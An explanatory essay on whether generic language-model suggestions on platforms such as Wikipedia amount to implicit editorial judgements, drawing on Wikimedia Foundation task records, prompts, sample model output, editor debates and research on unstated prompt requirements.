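# Off-the-shelf AI suggestions as editorial judgement, and who is responsible for them

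## What is an off-the-shelf model suggestion?

An off-the-shelf model suggestion is a change, flag or warning that a general-purpose language model produces for someone writing or editing on a platform, who may accept, alter or ignore it. A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. "Off-the-shelf" (or "generic") means that the platform uses the model as another organisation released it and steers it only with written instructions, without training it on the platform's past decisions.

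Wikipedia is the best-documented case because the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, plans its software on a public task tracker where engineers post their prompts, test results and doubts. The same arrangement exists elsewhere. In content moderation, a model checks whether a post breaks a written policy, and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts one model built for this, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on its own servers. In newsrooms, a model can suggest headlines, cuts or style corrections to an editor who approves the copy. Companies use writing assistants in a similar way. For example, the software firm Apollo GraphQL (2026) added a step to its publishing system in which a model checks documentation against the house style guide.

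### What the provider has already done to the model

The model provider, the organisation that trains and releases the model, starts with pretraining. It runs an enormous amount of text (web pages, books, code, and nearly always Wikipedia) through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. The result is a foundation model, which is usable for many tasks but awkward for most of them. For example, it can fluently continue a half-finished encyclopedia article, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

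Post-training fixes that. The provider collects examples of good answers and trains the model to imitate them. Then people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and the provider trains the model towards the kind they preferred. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Somebody has to decide what "preferred" means, including how much praise is too much in a biography, when a claim needs a hedge, and whether "controversial" is a fair word for a politician. The released model has tendencies on all of these, whether or not anyone at the provider wrote a rule about them.

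Fine-tuning means training a released model further on examples from one task or platform. For Wikipedia, this would mean collecting and labelling passages that break a given rule, then training the model on them. In the *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, a plan for trying out generic models, Wikimedia Foundation staff provisionally guessed that a generic model might handle copyediting at scale, that tone problems would need some fine-tuning, and that factual inconsistencies would need a dedicated model.

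Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The platform writes instructions in ordinary language, and its software places them before each piece of text. The model's answer depends on both the instructions and the text.

A platform that uses a model "without fine-tuning" and only writes prompts is still using a model that the provider has already tuned heavily, for its own purposes and towards its own norms. A clear instruction in the prompt can override a habit from that tuning, if the model follows it. Where the prompt leaves a matter open, the habit stands, and that is what "model default" means. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, group RLHF, fine-tuning and system prompts together as things that modify how a model processes information. They describe a stack in which the provider sets the base, the organisation deploying the model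 adds its own changes, and users add theirs. They warn that the combined effects become hard to trace to any one layer.

For example, a volunteer worked through an AI-generated list of typos on Wikipedia, fixed a good number, and skipped many that were either wrong or "Americanisations", according to a remark that staff copied into the Wikimedia Foundation's *[EPIC] Generate and present edit suggestions at scale*. English Wikipedia accepts both British and American spelling, depending on the article. Probably nobody had asked for American spelling. It is hard to tell from outside whether the tendency came from pretraining or post-training, and the volunteer had to weed out the results either way.

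### Wikipedia's rules and who writes them

Volunteers write Wikipedia's content rules, argue about them on public pages and apply them article by article. Each language edition has its own community and its own version of the rules. The English edition has three core content policies.

Neutral point of view requires an article to present the published views on its subject fairly and in proportion. Editors state uncontested facts plainly, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and avoid giving a fringe view the same standing as the mainstream one. Verifiability requires that a reader be able to check a claim against a published source. *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026), an article by the consultancy Notabilias for people drafting Wikipedia submissions, stresses that this is a different test from truth. The rule against original research bars editors from adding their own analysis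 or conclusions, even when each underlying fact has a source.

The guideline on reliable sources covers which publications count, based mainly on their reputation for checking facts. The answer also depends on the claim, so a newspaper that is reliable on an election may be poor on medicine. Another guideline, the Manual of Style, covers wording and layout. Among other things, it warns against puffery ("legendary"), weasel words ("some experts say"), and "recently", which goes out of date.

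An editor can often spot a weasel phrase from one sentence. Nobody can settle whether a source supports a claim without opening the source.

The Foundation hosts the site and develops its software, while volunteers write the content rules and protect their authority over them. In March 2026, according to Notabilias, English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 to restrict the use of language models for writing article text. Volunteers also have informal power over the software. For example, the Foundation paused a test of AI-generated article summaries after editors objected, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. A suggestion tool involves both groups because it applies the volunteers' rules using the Foundation's systems.

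### One suggestion, from model to screen

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Integrating real time edit checks in Visual Editor using ML* (2025) describes a hackathon prototype in enough detail for a reader to follow a suggestion through most of its stages.

The platform first picks a model from those that providers have chosen to release. The engineers tried OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Aya Expanse, from Cohere. Aya, which was trained in 23 languages, did better across languages. Both are open-weight models, meaning the provider publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The engineers ran the models locally.

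Alternatively, the platform can rent access to a model. It sends its text through an interface to machines that the provider or another company runs, and gets an answer back. Neumann and Singh point out that developers who work this way may have no insight into the model's inner workings. The company running the model may also add its own filters or retire the version that the platform tested.

A platform that runs open weights itself avoids some of this. It can freeze a version, keep unpublished drafts on its own servers and fine-tune the model later. It also takes on decisions that a platform renting a model never sees. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Host Qwen 3.6-27B as an inference service* records the choices staff made when setting up Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used a compressed version of the weights, switched off image input and made the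 model's step-by-step reasoning mode optional for each request. They also planned to cap each request at 32,768 tokens (word fragments), although the model can natively take about 262,000. None of these choices removes the provider's post-training, which is in the weights that the platform downloads.

The platform's engineers then write the prompt, which summarises the volunteers' rules. The first hackathon prompt covers seven rules, very unevenly. Neutral point of view gets five paragraphs of explanation, and puffery gets a list of 32 words to watch, including "award-winning" and "notable". The rule against original research gets a single question and a link to the policy page. The prototype has no step that opens the link, so the model's output on this rule depends mostly on its training. The prompt omits verifiability and reliable sources. It instructs the model to report a violation only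 when certain, and includes seven worked examples, six of which contain a violation. The engineers wrote that a real service would need a lot more work, but any prompt has to compress the rules, and whoever writes it chooses what to drop.

The engineers also decide what text the model receives. In the prototype, VisualEditor (the Wikipedia editing screen that shows a page roughly as readers see it) sends the model one paragraph at a time. The model does not receive the cited sources, earlier versions of the article, or the talk page, where volunteers may have spent months settling that paragraph's wording. The resulting suggestions are context-blind, meaning that they are made without the local facts a competent editor would look up.

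The model returns its output in a fixed format so that software can read it. One of the engineers' examples is the sentence "Some people say that Wikipedia is the best encyclopedia ever." The intended answer lists three violations (neutrality, puffery and weasel words) with a short message that picks out "best", "ever" and "Some people say". The platform controls the format and the examples, but no person writes the message for a new paragraph, and its wording depends on the provider's training as much as on the prompt.

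A model can produce far more suggestions than anyone wants to see, so the next step is to filter and rank them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Editing Suggestions* (2026) describes a later design that does this ahead of time, using a service that stores finished suggestions and looks them up by article title. In a load test, the service's median response time was 34 milliseconds, below the 100 milliseconds that the hackathon engineers had wanted for live checks. However, the suggestions are based on the article as it stood at some earlier date.

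Staff control most of the filtering. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[Milestone] Deploy LLM-generated MoS suggestions as experimental (Phase 1)* is the plan for showing model-written Manual of Style suggestions to experienced editors. In it, an engineer proposed choosing articles with enough edits that somebody would come across the suggestions, while avoiding the busiest ones. To find tone problems, the Wikimedia Foundation started from a list of article types and looked for paragraphs that its model gave a high probability of having them. In the plan for trying out generic models, however, staff meant to prompt the models to rank the suggestions as well as generate them. The model's defaults would then also partly determine which problems are treated as most important.

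Staff also decide which kinds of suggestion appear. Suggestion Mode, an optional feature that the Foundation switched on for English Wikipedia in February 2026, marks possible improvements throughout an article. Many of these come from simple rules or text matching, not a language model. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Define suggestions to include in Suggestion Mode MVP* lists the types that are on by default. Staff left one type off, about links that pass through redirect pages, because it was "too complicated and controversial", and pointed to warnings in the volunteers' own guideline. Volunteers have a say after that. MediaWiki's *Edit check/Configuration* explains that local administrators can change some settings for the related Edit Check feature by editing a configuration page, but until someone does, all the built-in defaults apply. Suggestion Mode's official description reflects this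 limit by calling the suggestions "community-configurable". An early draft had "community-defined", but a commenter in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Create final copy and illustration for VE Suggestion Mode beta feature* thought "configured" was more accurate.

The editor sees a card beside the text, with a reason for the suggestion and some buttons. The Wikimedia Foundation's designers control the card's form. The Foundation's *Writing for machine-assisted experiences* bases a card's title on the task, not the technology, and requires no label identifying a model on a card that flags or recommends something. Editors should be warned that suggestions can be wrong, though the warning may appear in the instructions instead of on the card. The August 2026 deployment plan still left open how volunteers might change the wording on the model-written cards.

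The designers also distinguish two kinds of card in the Wikimedia Foundation's *[SPIKE] Clarify the distinctions between an "Edit Check" and an "Edit Suggestion"*. An Edit Check responds to something the person has just written and requires an explicit choice, which can be to decline. An Edit Suggestion is an invitation and cannot block publishing. Both are suggestions in the broad sense, since the person can refuse either. In the last stage, the person editing decides whether to accept, and an accepted change enters the article's public history under their account. But the designers wanted Edit Suggestions to do more than speed up edits that people already had in mind. They judged a suggestion's success partly by whether it led someone to make an edit they would probably not have thought of.

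## What has Wikipedia tried so far?

The Wikimedia Foundation first considered policy-checking prompts as a way to measure edits rather than to advise editors. In late 2024 its Editing Team was developing Tone Check, which warns people about non-neutral wording, and Paste Check, which deals with text copied from elsewhere. The team wanted to know whether these features led to better edits. An engineer, Santhosh, had written a prompt that asks a language model to compare the text before and after an edit and list, with links, any content policies the edit breaks. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *[SPIKE] Investigate how approach Santhosh proposed could enable us to detect presence/absence*, the team called the outcome promising and wondered whether the method would work reliably and at scale.

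Santhosh was more cautious in the notes. Santhosh had made up the test texts by hand in plain text, whereas real edits are in wikitext, the site's markup language. A vandal can hide a bad link behind harmless words, and a plain-text comparison would miss it. Santhosh was also unsure how well a model could follow changes to tables and templates, or small edits scattered across a long article. Santhosh proposed trying the prompt on real edits next, but staff posted no results from such a trial on the task.

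The May 2025 hackathon prototype used a similar prompt, but Wikimedia Foundation engineers designed it to help new editors while they were still writing, so the model's output went straight to them. A wrong answer in a measurement tool adds some noise to a statistic, but here it could make newcomers think they had broken a rule when they hadn't. The engineers used the generic model only as a demonstration and expected to fine-tune smaller models for a real service. By the end of the year, staff were exploring whether a generic model could do some of the work without fine-tuning.

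### The paused article summaries

In June 2025 the Foundation announced a much more visible experiment, a two-week, opt-in test of machine-written summaries at the top of articles on the mobile site. The model was a larger version of Aya Expanse, which the hackathon engineers had used a month before. The summaries were meant to make difficult articles easier to read. According to ActuIA's *The Experimentation of AI-Generated Wikipedia Article Summaries Comes to an Abrupt Halt*, the web team also wanted to test ways of displaying them before considering how to moderate them. ActuIA dates the start to June 2 and the halt to the next day.

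Many editors were appalled. One, quoted by 404 Media, predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Another objected that the summaries would put a single contributor with known reliability and neutrality problems at the top of any article, and nobody else would have any editorial control over what it wrote. Human editors also introduce errors and bias, this editor wrote, but there are so many of them that it evens out. The summaries carried a yellow "unverified" label, but it gave editors no control over the text.

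*"Yuck": Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* reported that a Foundation manager conceded staff could have introduced the idea better when they raised it on a volunteer forum in March. According to Mediaweek's *Wikimedia pauses AI summaries trial after backlash*, a spokesperson promised to work more closely with editors before any further AI tools went live. The Foundation said it had paused the trial, and it did not rule out generative AI for readers.

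Once the feature is on, readers see the model's summary as published text, and most of them can't check it against the article's sources. When the Foundation shows a suggestion to an editor instead, the article doesn't change until the editor accepts it. The editor can first check the sources and the talk page, and other volunteers can see the edit in the article's history and undo it.

The Wikimedia Foundation's design guidance, *Machine assistance*, calls for detailed disclosure of machine-generated summaries, including an early notice, a disclaimer, a way to give feedback and, where available, supporting detail such as sources. It calls for only basic disclosure of editing suggestions from a model, on the grounds that these outputs are predictable and interpretable and their uses are lower-risk. This seems right for correcting a typo but less convincing for a suggestion that changes what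 a sentence claims, because readers see no label once an editor accepts it. The risk then depends on how carefully editors check suggestions, which is an empirical question.

Some volunteers favoured roughly the same limit. Staff collected their comments in the Wikimedia Foundation's *[EPIC] Generate and present edit suggestions at scale*. Polygnotus wanted AI that could propose improvements but was "incapable of doing anything" by itself. Another editor, asilvering, welcomed AI help with Wikipedia's problems if it worked, and pointed out that editors already used it with mixed success and fairly little pushback. Levivich hoped for a model that would compare an article with its sources and post suggested changes on the talk page. Levivich also imagined a model later bringing in sources the article did not yet cite, but did not think AI was ready for that. Staff picked these comments while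 planning a suggestion tool, so they aren't a survey of opinion, but they show that some editors wanted this kind of help.

The Foundation's public AI strategy also leans towards supporting editors and readers instead of generating content. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, by carwilb, gives a principled and a practical reason for this choice. The principle is that Wikipedia's distinctive value lies in being written by people. The practical concern is that Wikipedia has few editors for its number of articles, and they could not patrol and fact-check large numbers of automatically generated ones. Suggestions might ease that shortage, but bad suggestions that people accept would add to the patrolling.

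### Prompting generic models over a sample of articles

In September 2025 staff listed five ways to produce suggestions in bulk, in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Suggestion engine*. They could:

- run the existing checks over whole articles
- let people write simple text-matching rules
- reuse the logic in volunteers' own scripts and filters
- bring in the link and image suggestions that another team had already built
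- try a generic machine-learning model

Whatever the method, newcomers had to be likely to come across the suggestions and had to find them compelling. Patrollers, the volunteers who review recent edits, had to consider the resulting edits constructive.

The Wikimedia Foundation explored generic models separately that autumn. In the first version of the plan, staff would prompt readily available models to generate, rank and score suggestions for 300 English Wikipedia articles, allowing a "deeper evaluation" of quality across different groups of articles. Staff would also document why they chose those models and articles and how they developed the prompts, and perhaps build a demonstration in the editing screen.

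The revised plan was more modest. The Wikimedia Foundation cut the sample to 150 articles and aimed for a "rough, anecdotal understanding" of whether the suggestions were useful. Staff described the work as an early exploration, not the development of a feature. They wanted to find out which models and prompts worked best, and whether it was worth pursuing a single model that makes many kinds of suggestion. They planned to look at:

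- the kinds of task the models produced, such as copyediting, tone, verifiability, citation formatting and the reliability of references
- how many tasks of each kind there were
- roughly how good or bad the tasks were
- roughly what risks the approach carried

They would then sort the tasks into classes, starting with three: low-risk tasks for a generic model (copyediting), tasks that needed some fine-tuning (tone), and specialised tasks for a dedicated model (factual inconsistencies). Staff wrote down these classes and examples before judging any output.

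The scheme combines the harm a bad suggestion could do with the model's ability to make a good one, although the two can differ. A model may copyedit very fluently and still change the meaning of a sentence, in which case the task is not so low-risk. The three examples also omit verifiability and the reliability of references, although both were on the list of tasks to look for. The plan does not specify who would judge the suggestions. This hardly matters for an anecdotal first look, but a staff engineer and a volunteer who knows the article might well disagree about what counts as a good edit.

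The Foundation had posted no results on the task by March 2026, and the fields for weekly progress, metrics and lessons were still empty. Staff later went ahead with model-written style suggestions, so they presumably saw something encouraging, but the task doesn't include the evidence for that decision.

The closest public material to the missing results of the 150-article exploration is raw model output that gkyziridis (2026), in *Promptathon*, posted to the Foundation's task tracker on January 15, 2026. The model was gemma3:4b, a small open-weight model from Google, run on 15 short article texts. For each text, it proposed edits, each with a reason and an importance score. The task was very similar to the exploration's, but nothing in the post links the two, so this output can't replace the missing results.

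There are 55 suggestions in all, and some are sensible. The model caught an inconsistent spelling of a Bulgarian shot putter's surname, corrected "good will" to "goodwill", and changed "who" to "which" for a company. Others are bad:

- For a living Swedish squash player, the model added a birthplace, Växjö. The text states only that he represented a club there. The stated reason was that a birth location is standard biographical information.
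- It renamed the South Dakota Legislature the "Legislative Assembly", on the grounds that this was more common on Wikipedia.
- It changed "flavours" to "flavors" in an article about a snack from Manipur, in India. The explanation mentioned conciseness and formality but not the switch to American spelling.
- It replaced a plain statement that a Japanese surgeon was among the first to perform a certain operation with "pioneering work", calling this more "impactful". "Pioneering" is one of the puffery words that the hackathon prompt had told its model to flag.

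The model's importance scores were worse than its suggestions. In nine of the 55 cases, the edited text is identical to the original. One of those, with the reason "Sentence is already correct", received a score of 90, the highest in the set, while the useful surname correction got 10. The model also seems to have used different scales for different articles. Every score was 10 or below in the article on a Sri Lankan frog, but scores went up to 85 in the one on a Swedish pop group. A platform that sorted these suggestions by score would put several useless ones near the top.

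These suggestions show little about what models can do in general, because Gemma3:4b is tiny by the standards of late 2026 and the post does not include the prompt. The Qwen model that the Foundation later set up is nearly seven times as large and would probably invent fewer birthplaces. But a few of the suggestions have little to do with the model's size. In an article about a town in western France, the model deleted the Breton and Gallo names as "redundant information". Some people might defend that cut, though anyone who cares about regional languages would object to it. A better model could make the same cut and give a more persuasive reason.

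### The Manual of Style suggestions

Meanwhile, staff were building the interface where editors would see the results. In April 2025 an engineer had proposed a "suggestion mode" that would apply the existing checks to a whole article instead of just the editor's own changes. One working definition in the staff notes was "Show me Checks applied to content I didn't write." In the same notes, staff asked how clear it needed to be whether an AI, a volunteer or the platform had authored a check.

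Suggestion Mode launched on English Wikipedia as an optional beta feature on February 10, 2026, five days after the target date in the Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Deploy Suggestion Mode MVP as a beta feature (en.wiki)*. Staff scheduled other languages for later so that volunteers had time to translate the interface. Anyone who turned the feature on, whatever their experience, could get its regular suggestions, but staff excluded suggestions marked "experimental" from this set.

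Staff also planned to interview experienced editors, who write Wikipedia's policies. The research questions in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Gather qualitative feedback about Suggestion Mode MVP (Sr. Contributors)* included which suggestions these editors considered aligned or misaligned with the policies, and which were suitable for a person's first edit. Staff closed the task as resolved but left the space for findings empty.

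The model-written suggestions based on the Manual of Style came next, as experimental ones. The Foundation planned to release them in stages:

| Who would see them | Planned start | What staff wanted to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced English Wikipedia editors with Suggestion Mode on | August 6, 2026 | Whether to extend the suggestions to more languages |
| Experienced editors on thirteen other Wikipedias | Early September 2026 | Whether the suggestions were reliable enough to test on newcomers |
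| Newcomers editing on the mobile site | Early in the October–December quarter of 2026 | Whether to turn the suggestions on for newcomers by default |

Starting with experienced editors makes sense because they know the style rules and are more likely than first-time editors to reject a bad suggestion. It also gave volunteers an early say, which they felt they hadn't had with the summaries. However, in late July, about ten days before the target date, how to evaluate the suggestions was still an open question on the Wikimedia Foundation's *[Milestone] Deploy LLM-generated MoS suggestions as experimental (Phase 1)*. Staff hadn't set a pass mark, such as a maximum share of false flags.

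An engineer on the same task described two ways to run the trial. Editors could come across suggestions only after opening a page to edit it, or staff could tell them beforehand which pages had some. The engineer preferred the first, which is closer to how people would normally use the feature but needs many more suggestions. It also makes a systematic review harder, because each editor sees only the suggestions on the pages they edit. A published list would have let volunteers check the whole batch and count the errors.

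The second stage covered the French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Russian, Portuguese, Chinese, Polish, Hebrew, Arabic, Korean, Vietnamese and Bengali Wikipedias. These communities have their own style rules, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *[Milestone] Deploy LLM-generated MoS suggestions as experimental (Phase 2)* (2026) does not explain how the suggestions would take account of them.

The third stage is a randomised comparison among newcomers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Launch controlled experiment of LLM-generated MoS Suggestions* says that by then staff and experienced volunteers "will have assumedly determined" the first batch to be reliable. This is ordinary project planning, since nobody would run the third stage if the first two had failed, but it is not a finding that the suggestions are reliable.

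The public record doesn't show whether any of this happened on schedule. The English Wikipedia task was still open in late July with no status beside its August date, and the thirteen-language task was in the same state on August 25. Neither includes an opinion from an editor who had used the suggestions. On August 24, *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) covered that month's main debates in *The Signpost*, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. It reported on a new rule about AI-written pages and a call for the Foundation's chief executive to resign, but did not mention the style suggestions. If the suggestions had launched and caused a revolt like the one over summaries, the article would probably have covered it. But few people may notice an experimental option inside an optional feature, so the lack of coverage is very little evidence of the suggestions'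 quality.

### Do the suggestions fit the March 2026 guideline?

Between the first experiments and the planned rollout, English Wikipedia's volunteers changed their own rules. In November 2025 they had adopted a very short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). It did not cover adding model-written paragraphs to an existing article. Meanwhile, reports to administrators about AI-related problems were accumulating and editors felt overwhelmed, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

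On March 20, 2026, editors accepted the stronger version by the 44 to 2 vote. Wikipedia's guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, now prohibits using these models to "generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors can use them to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. They can also ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline also warns that models can do more than they are asked and change the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it.

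The second exception narrowed within a week. The first version allowed "refinements to their own writing". By March 27, the version reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits to their own writing".

Suggestion Mode covers text that other people wrote, and on a strict reading, an editor who accepts a model-written suggestion for such text is not following this guideline. If an editor accepts a model's new wording for someone else's paragraph, a language model has rewritten article content. Neither exception applies, because the paragraph isn't the editor's own writing and no translation is involved. The narrowing in March supports this reading, as does Wikipedia's essay on large language models, which in June 2026 summarised the exception as basic copyediting of "one's own work". The essay isn't binding, but it gives some idea of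 how editors understand the rule.

The strict reading also fits the reason for the warning. People who recently wrote a paragraph have probably read its sources and will notice if a copyedit changes the claim, but someone who comes to an old paragraph through a suggestion card may have read none of them.

The permissive reading starts from the words "article content". A card that marks "some experts say" as vague gives the editor a message and leaves them to find out which experts and do the writing. On this reading, the card has not generated or rewritten any of the article. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models supports this view, since it accepts the ban but maintains that models can still serve purposes outside content generation. The guideline also allows for exceptions in general terms, as Wikipedia's guidelines usually do. A suggestion that waits for a person's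 approval is at least not a direct edit, which Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales opposed in June 2026. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he did not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing and called its fabrications "very, very bad", even though newer models had reduced them.

The 44 editors can't have meant that replacement wording becomes an editor's "own writing" once they approve it. The exception would then cover almost anything, including a whole model-written article that somebody had read and liked.

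The better answer probably depends on what the card contains. Flags that leave the wording to the editor seem compatible with the guideline. Ready-made replacements for other people's sentences are hard to reconcile with it, except perhaps for corrections too small to count as rewriting. The Foundation has tried both. The hackathon prototype returned flags with explanations, and the January output was replacement text. For the Manual of Style suggestions, staff promised editors "concrete, and actionable improvements", which could mean either.

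The guideline applies to editors. If a newcomer accepts a replacement sentence suggested by the Foundation, the edit appears under the newcomer's name, and other volunteers may hold the newcomer to a rule that the newcomer has never heard of. Deletion, the harshest response, is unlikely because the rule that Czarking0 and colleagues reported in August covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages", and one accepted style change would not turn an article into such a page. But a patroller could still undo the edit and warn the newcomer for following the site's own advice.

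## When does a suggestion amount to an editorial judgement?

An editorial judgement is a choice about what to publish, change, question or leave alone, under a standard that does not settle the case by itself. If a style guide bans a word outright, deleting the word takes no judgement. If a policy asks for a fair summary of a dispute, somebody has to work out what is fair. (The phrase also has narrower legal meanings, which matter for liability.)

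The argument that generic models make such choices on a platform's behalf has four premises:

1. An editorial judgement is a choice under a standard that leaves some cases open.
2. Platforms' written policies leave many cases open.
3. Where the prompt doesn't settle a case either, the model's defaults do.
4. The resulting suggestions affect what people see and change.

If all four premises hold for a suggestion, the system has made an implicit editorial judgement, because it has settled an editorial question that nobody at the platform expressly decided. Many suggestions fail at least one premise, so the argument doesn't imply that every suggestion is an editorial judgement.

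### Doesn't a spell checker do the same?

Spell checkers have marked up people's writing for decades, and hardly anyone calls them editors, which is right for most of what they do. Any English-language publication would treat "recieve" as an error, so correcting it takes no judgement, whether a dictionary or a language model does it. The first premise already excludes such cases.

But spell checkers and similar tools make some editorial choices. A spell checker set to British English marks "color" as a mistake. In 2018, predictive keyboards from Google and Apple completed "police" as "policeman", according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*. These are small choices about style and how to describe people, though the "policeman" completion is fairly contentious.

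A writer can usually see which dictionary a spell checker uses, switch to another and add words to it. A generic model has no such setting unless somebody supplies one. Google's engineers did this for Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that proposes the rest of a sentence as a person types. They gave the model each writer's locale, which helped it distinguish "behavior" from "behaviour" (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Gmail Smart Compose*). The model that changed "flavours" to "flavors" in the article about a snack from Manipur applied an American default with no notice to the writer. The spell-checker comparison therefore excludes many typo corrections from editorial judgement, but not the choice of whose spelling counts as correct.

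### How much do written rules leave open?

Legal philosophers have long argued about how far written law settles what a judge should do. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) applies that debate, especially the work of H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin, to the training of language models. For Dworkin, a rule either applies to a case or doesn't, whereas someone has to weigh a principle against other principles. Wikipedia's neutrality policy works mostly like a principle, since no formula converts a view's prominence into a number of sentences.

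Buyl and colleagues distinguish cases where the principles agree on an answer, where they conflict, and where none favours either option. The last two leave room for discretion. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o assess which answer better fitted each of 21 principles, using two collections of paired chatbot answers. The principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20% of pairs. The share that left room for discretion is higher, because in some of the other pairs no principle favoured either answer. The answers were about safety, and the share could be quite different for an encyclopedia's content rules, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

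Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that community moderators discuss edge cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as norms change. The written policy is only one part of this process, and the easiest part to paste into a prompt.

### "Award-winning" and "landmark"

The prompt from the May 2025 hackathon shows how the open cases get settled. Its list of puffery words to watch includes "award-winning" and "landmark". Here are two sentences, both invented for this example, about a novel that does not exist:

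- "Two histories of the country's literature call the award-winning novel, which took the Harrow Prize in 1987, a landmark." (Footnotes cite both histories and the prize.)
- "This award-winning novel is a landmark of modern fiction that no reader will ever forget." (There is no footnote.)

Most editors would delete or rewrite the advertising sentence. The sentence about the literary histories is harder to judge because it attributes "landmark" to published sources, which follows the neutrality policy. An editor might cut "award-winning" because the sentence goes on to name the prize, or might leave it. The editor might also want to know whether the two histories are good and whether other critics disagree with them.

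Wikipedia's volunteers chose to list these words as "words to watch" in the site's Manual of Style. The guideline exempts quotations and suggests that editors who can't improve a passage themselves add a notice asking others to help. It leaves an editor to decide whether a particular use of "landmark", for example, is a problem.

The Wikimedia Foundation's engineers shortened the guideline for their prompt, keeping the list, adding a one-sentence question about promotional or overly enthusiastic language, and dropping the exemption for quotations. If the first sentence had quoted a historian's words, "a landmark", the guideline would exempt the word, but nothing in the prompt would. The engineers' worked examples also lean towards flagging. In one, a sentence describes a "legendary" artist and a "masterpiece", and the expected answer flags both words, although "masterpiece" is not on the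 list. No example shows a listed word used acceptably, and the harmless example says only that some software was created in 1983.

The prompt is not entirely consistent either. Two sample replies concern the phrase "glorious murder", and one lists only a neutrality violation while the other also lists original research. In the second version of the prompt, the sample reply describes the sentence about the software as "factual and sourced", though that sentence has no source.

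That leaves the model to determine whether attribution makes a listed word acceptable, whether "award-winning" is a fact when the sentence names the award, and whether the card should mention puffery, neutrality or both, and how sternly. The engineers could have answered some of these questions in another line or two, but only if they had thought of them first.

A model that flags both sentences in the same way treats a list of words to watch as a list of words to avoid, a policy that the volunteers did not adopt and the engineers probably did not intend. A model that flags only the advertising does what most editors would want, but that choice still depends heavily on its defaults. An implicit editorial judgement can therefore be a good one. We would need to measure how often real models get such cases right.

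The engineers' copy of the list, which the model works from, can also differ from the community's. One stored copy of the guideline includes "greatest", which the prompt lacks, either because the volunteers added the word later or because the engineers left it out.

### Isn't the prompt the platform's own decision?

The platform writes the prompt, so anything the prompt settles is the platform's own choice. For instance, its engineers left out the exemption for quotations. The platform also picks the model and switches the feature on, but this does not make every suggestion its own choice.

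It is less convincing for what the prompt leaves open. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 requirements that developers might plausibly have for three tasks, such as writing product descriptions. They gave models prompts that stated half of a task's requirements and checked whether the models met the other half anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. The researchers think providers build the more universal preferences into models during post-training.

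Editorial rules have many conditions. "Landmark" is fine if a good source uses it and the text attributes it, if it appears in a quotation, or if the subject is a literal landmark, such as a lighthouse. Stronger models guessed better in the experiment, and today's models are stronger still. But they are presumably getting better at guessing what most developers want, and Wikipedia's rules are unusual.

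The defaults can also change while the prompt stays the same. When Yang and colleagues moved from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmable output where the prompt had not asked for it. Large drops like this were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A model update could therefore slightly change the house style of a platform that rents its model.

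Writing everything down doesn't fully solve this. Models followed each instruction less reliably as the researchers added more instructions, and accuracy fell by as much as 19%.

Even the wording of a stated rule can have effects that nobody chose. For *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at the music service Spotify used GPT-4o-mini to sort 2,115 playlist requests under a moderation policy. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly the same. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but the model gave different verdicts on some requests. The person who chooses the punctuation doesn't know which verdicts it will change. Palla and colleagues add that when a verdict is wrong, it is difficult to tell whether the policy text, the model's reading of it, or both caused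 the error.

Neumann and colleagues also point out that a model provider's instructions can take priority over those of the companies that build on its model, so a provider's rule may override one that the platform thought was firm. This matters less for a platform that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and writes the top-level instructions itself, as the Foundation's engineers did.

A platform that gives a model an open instruction is in a similar position to a newspaper editor who tells a new subeditor to "fix the tone". The platform has authorised the changes without choosing each one, though it may well have to answer for them.

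### How sure should a model be before it flags something?

Any system that flags problems will flag some passages that are fine and miss some that aren't. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so someone has to decide how bad each kind is.

Let F be the cost of a false flag, M the cost of a missed problem, and p the probability that a passage has a problem. Flagging the passage is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Flagging is the cheaper option when

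(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

This is a simple case of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001): choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. The simple case assumes that correct decisions have zero cost and that the probabilities are accurate.

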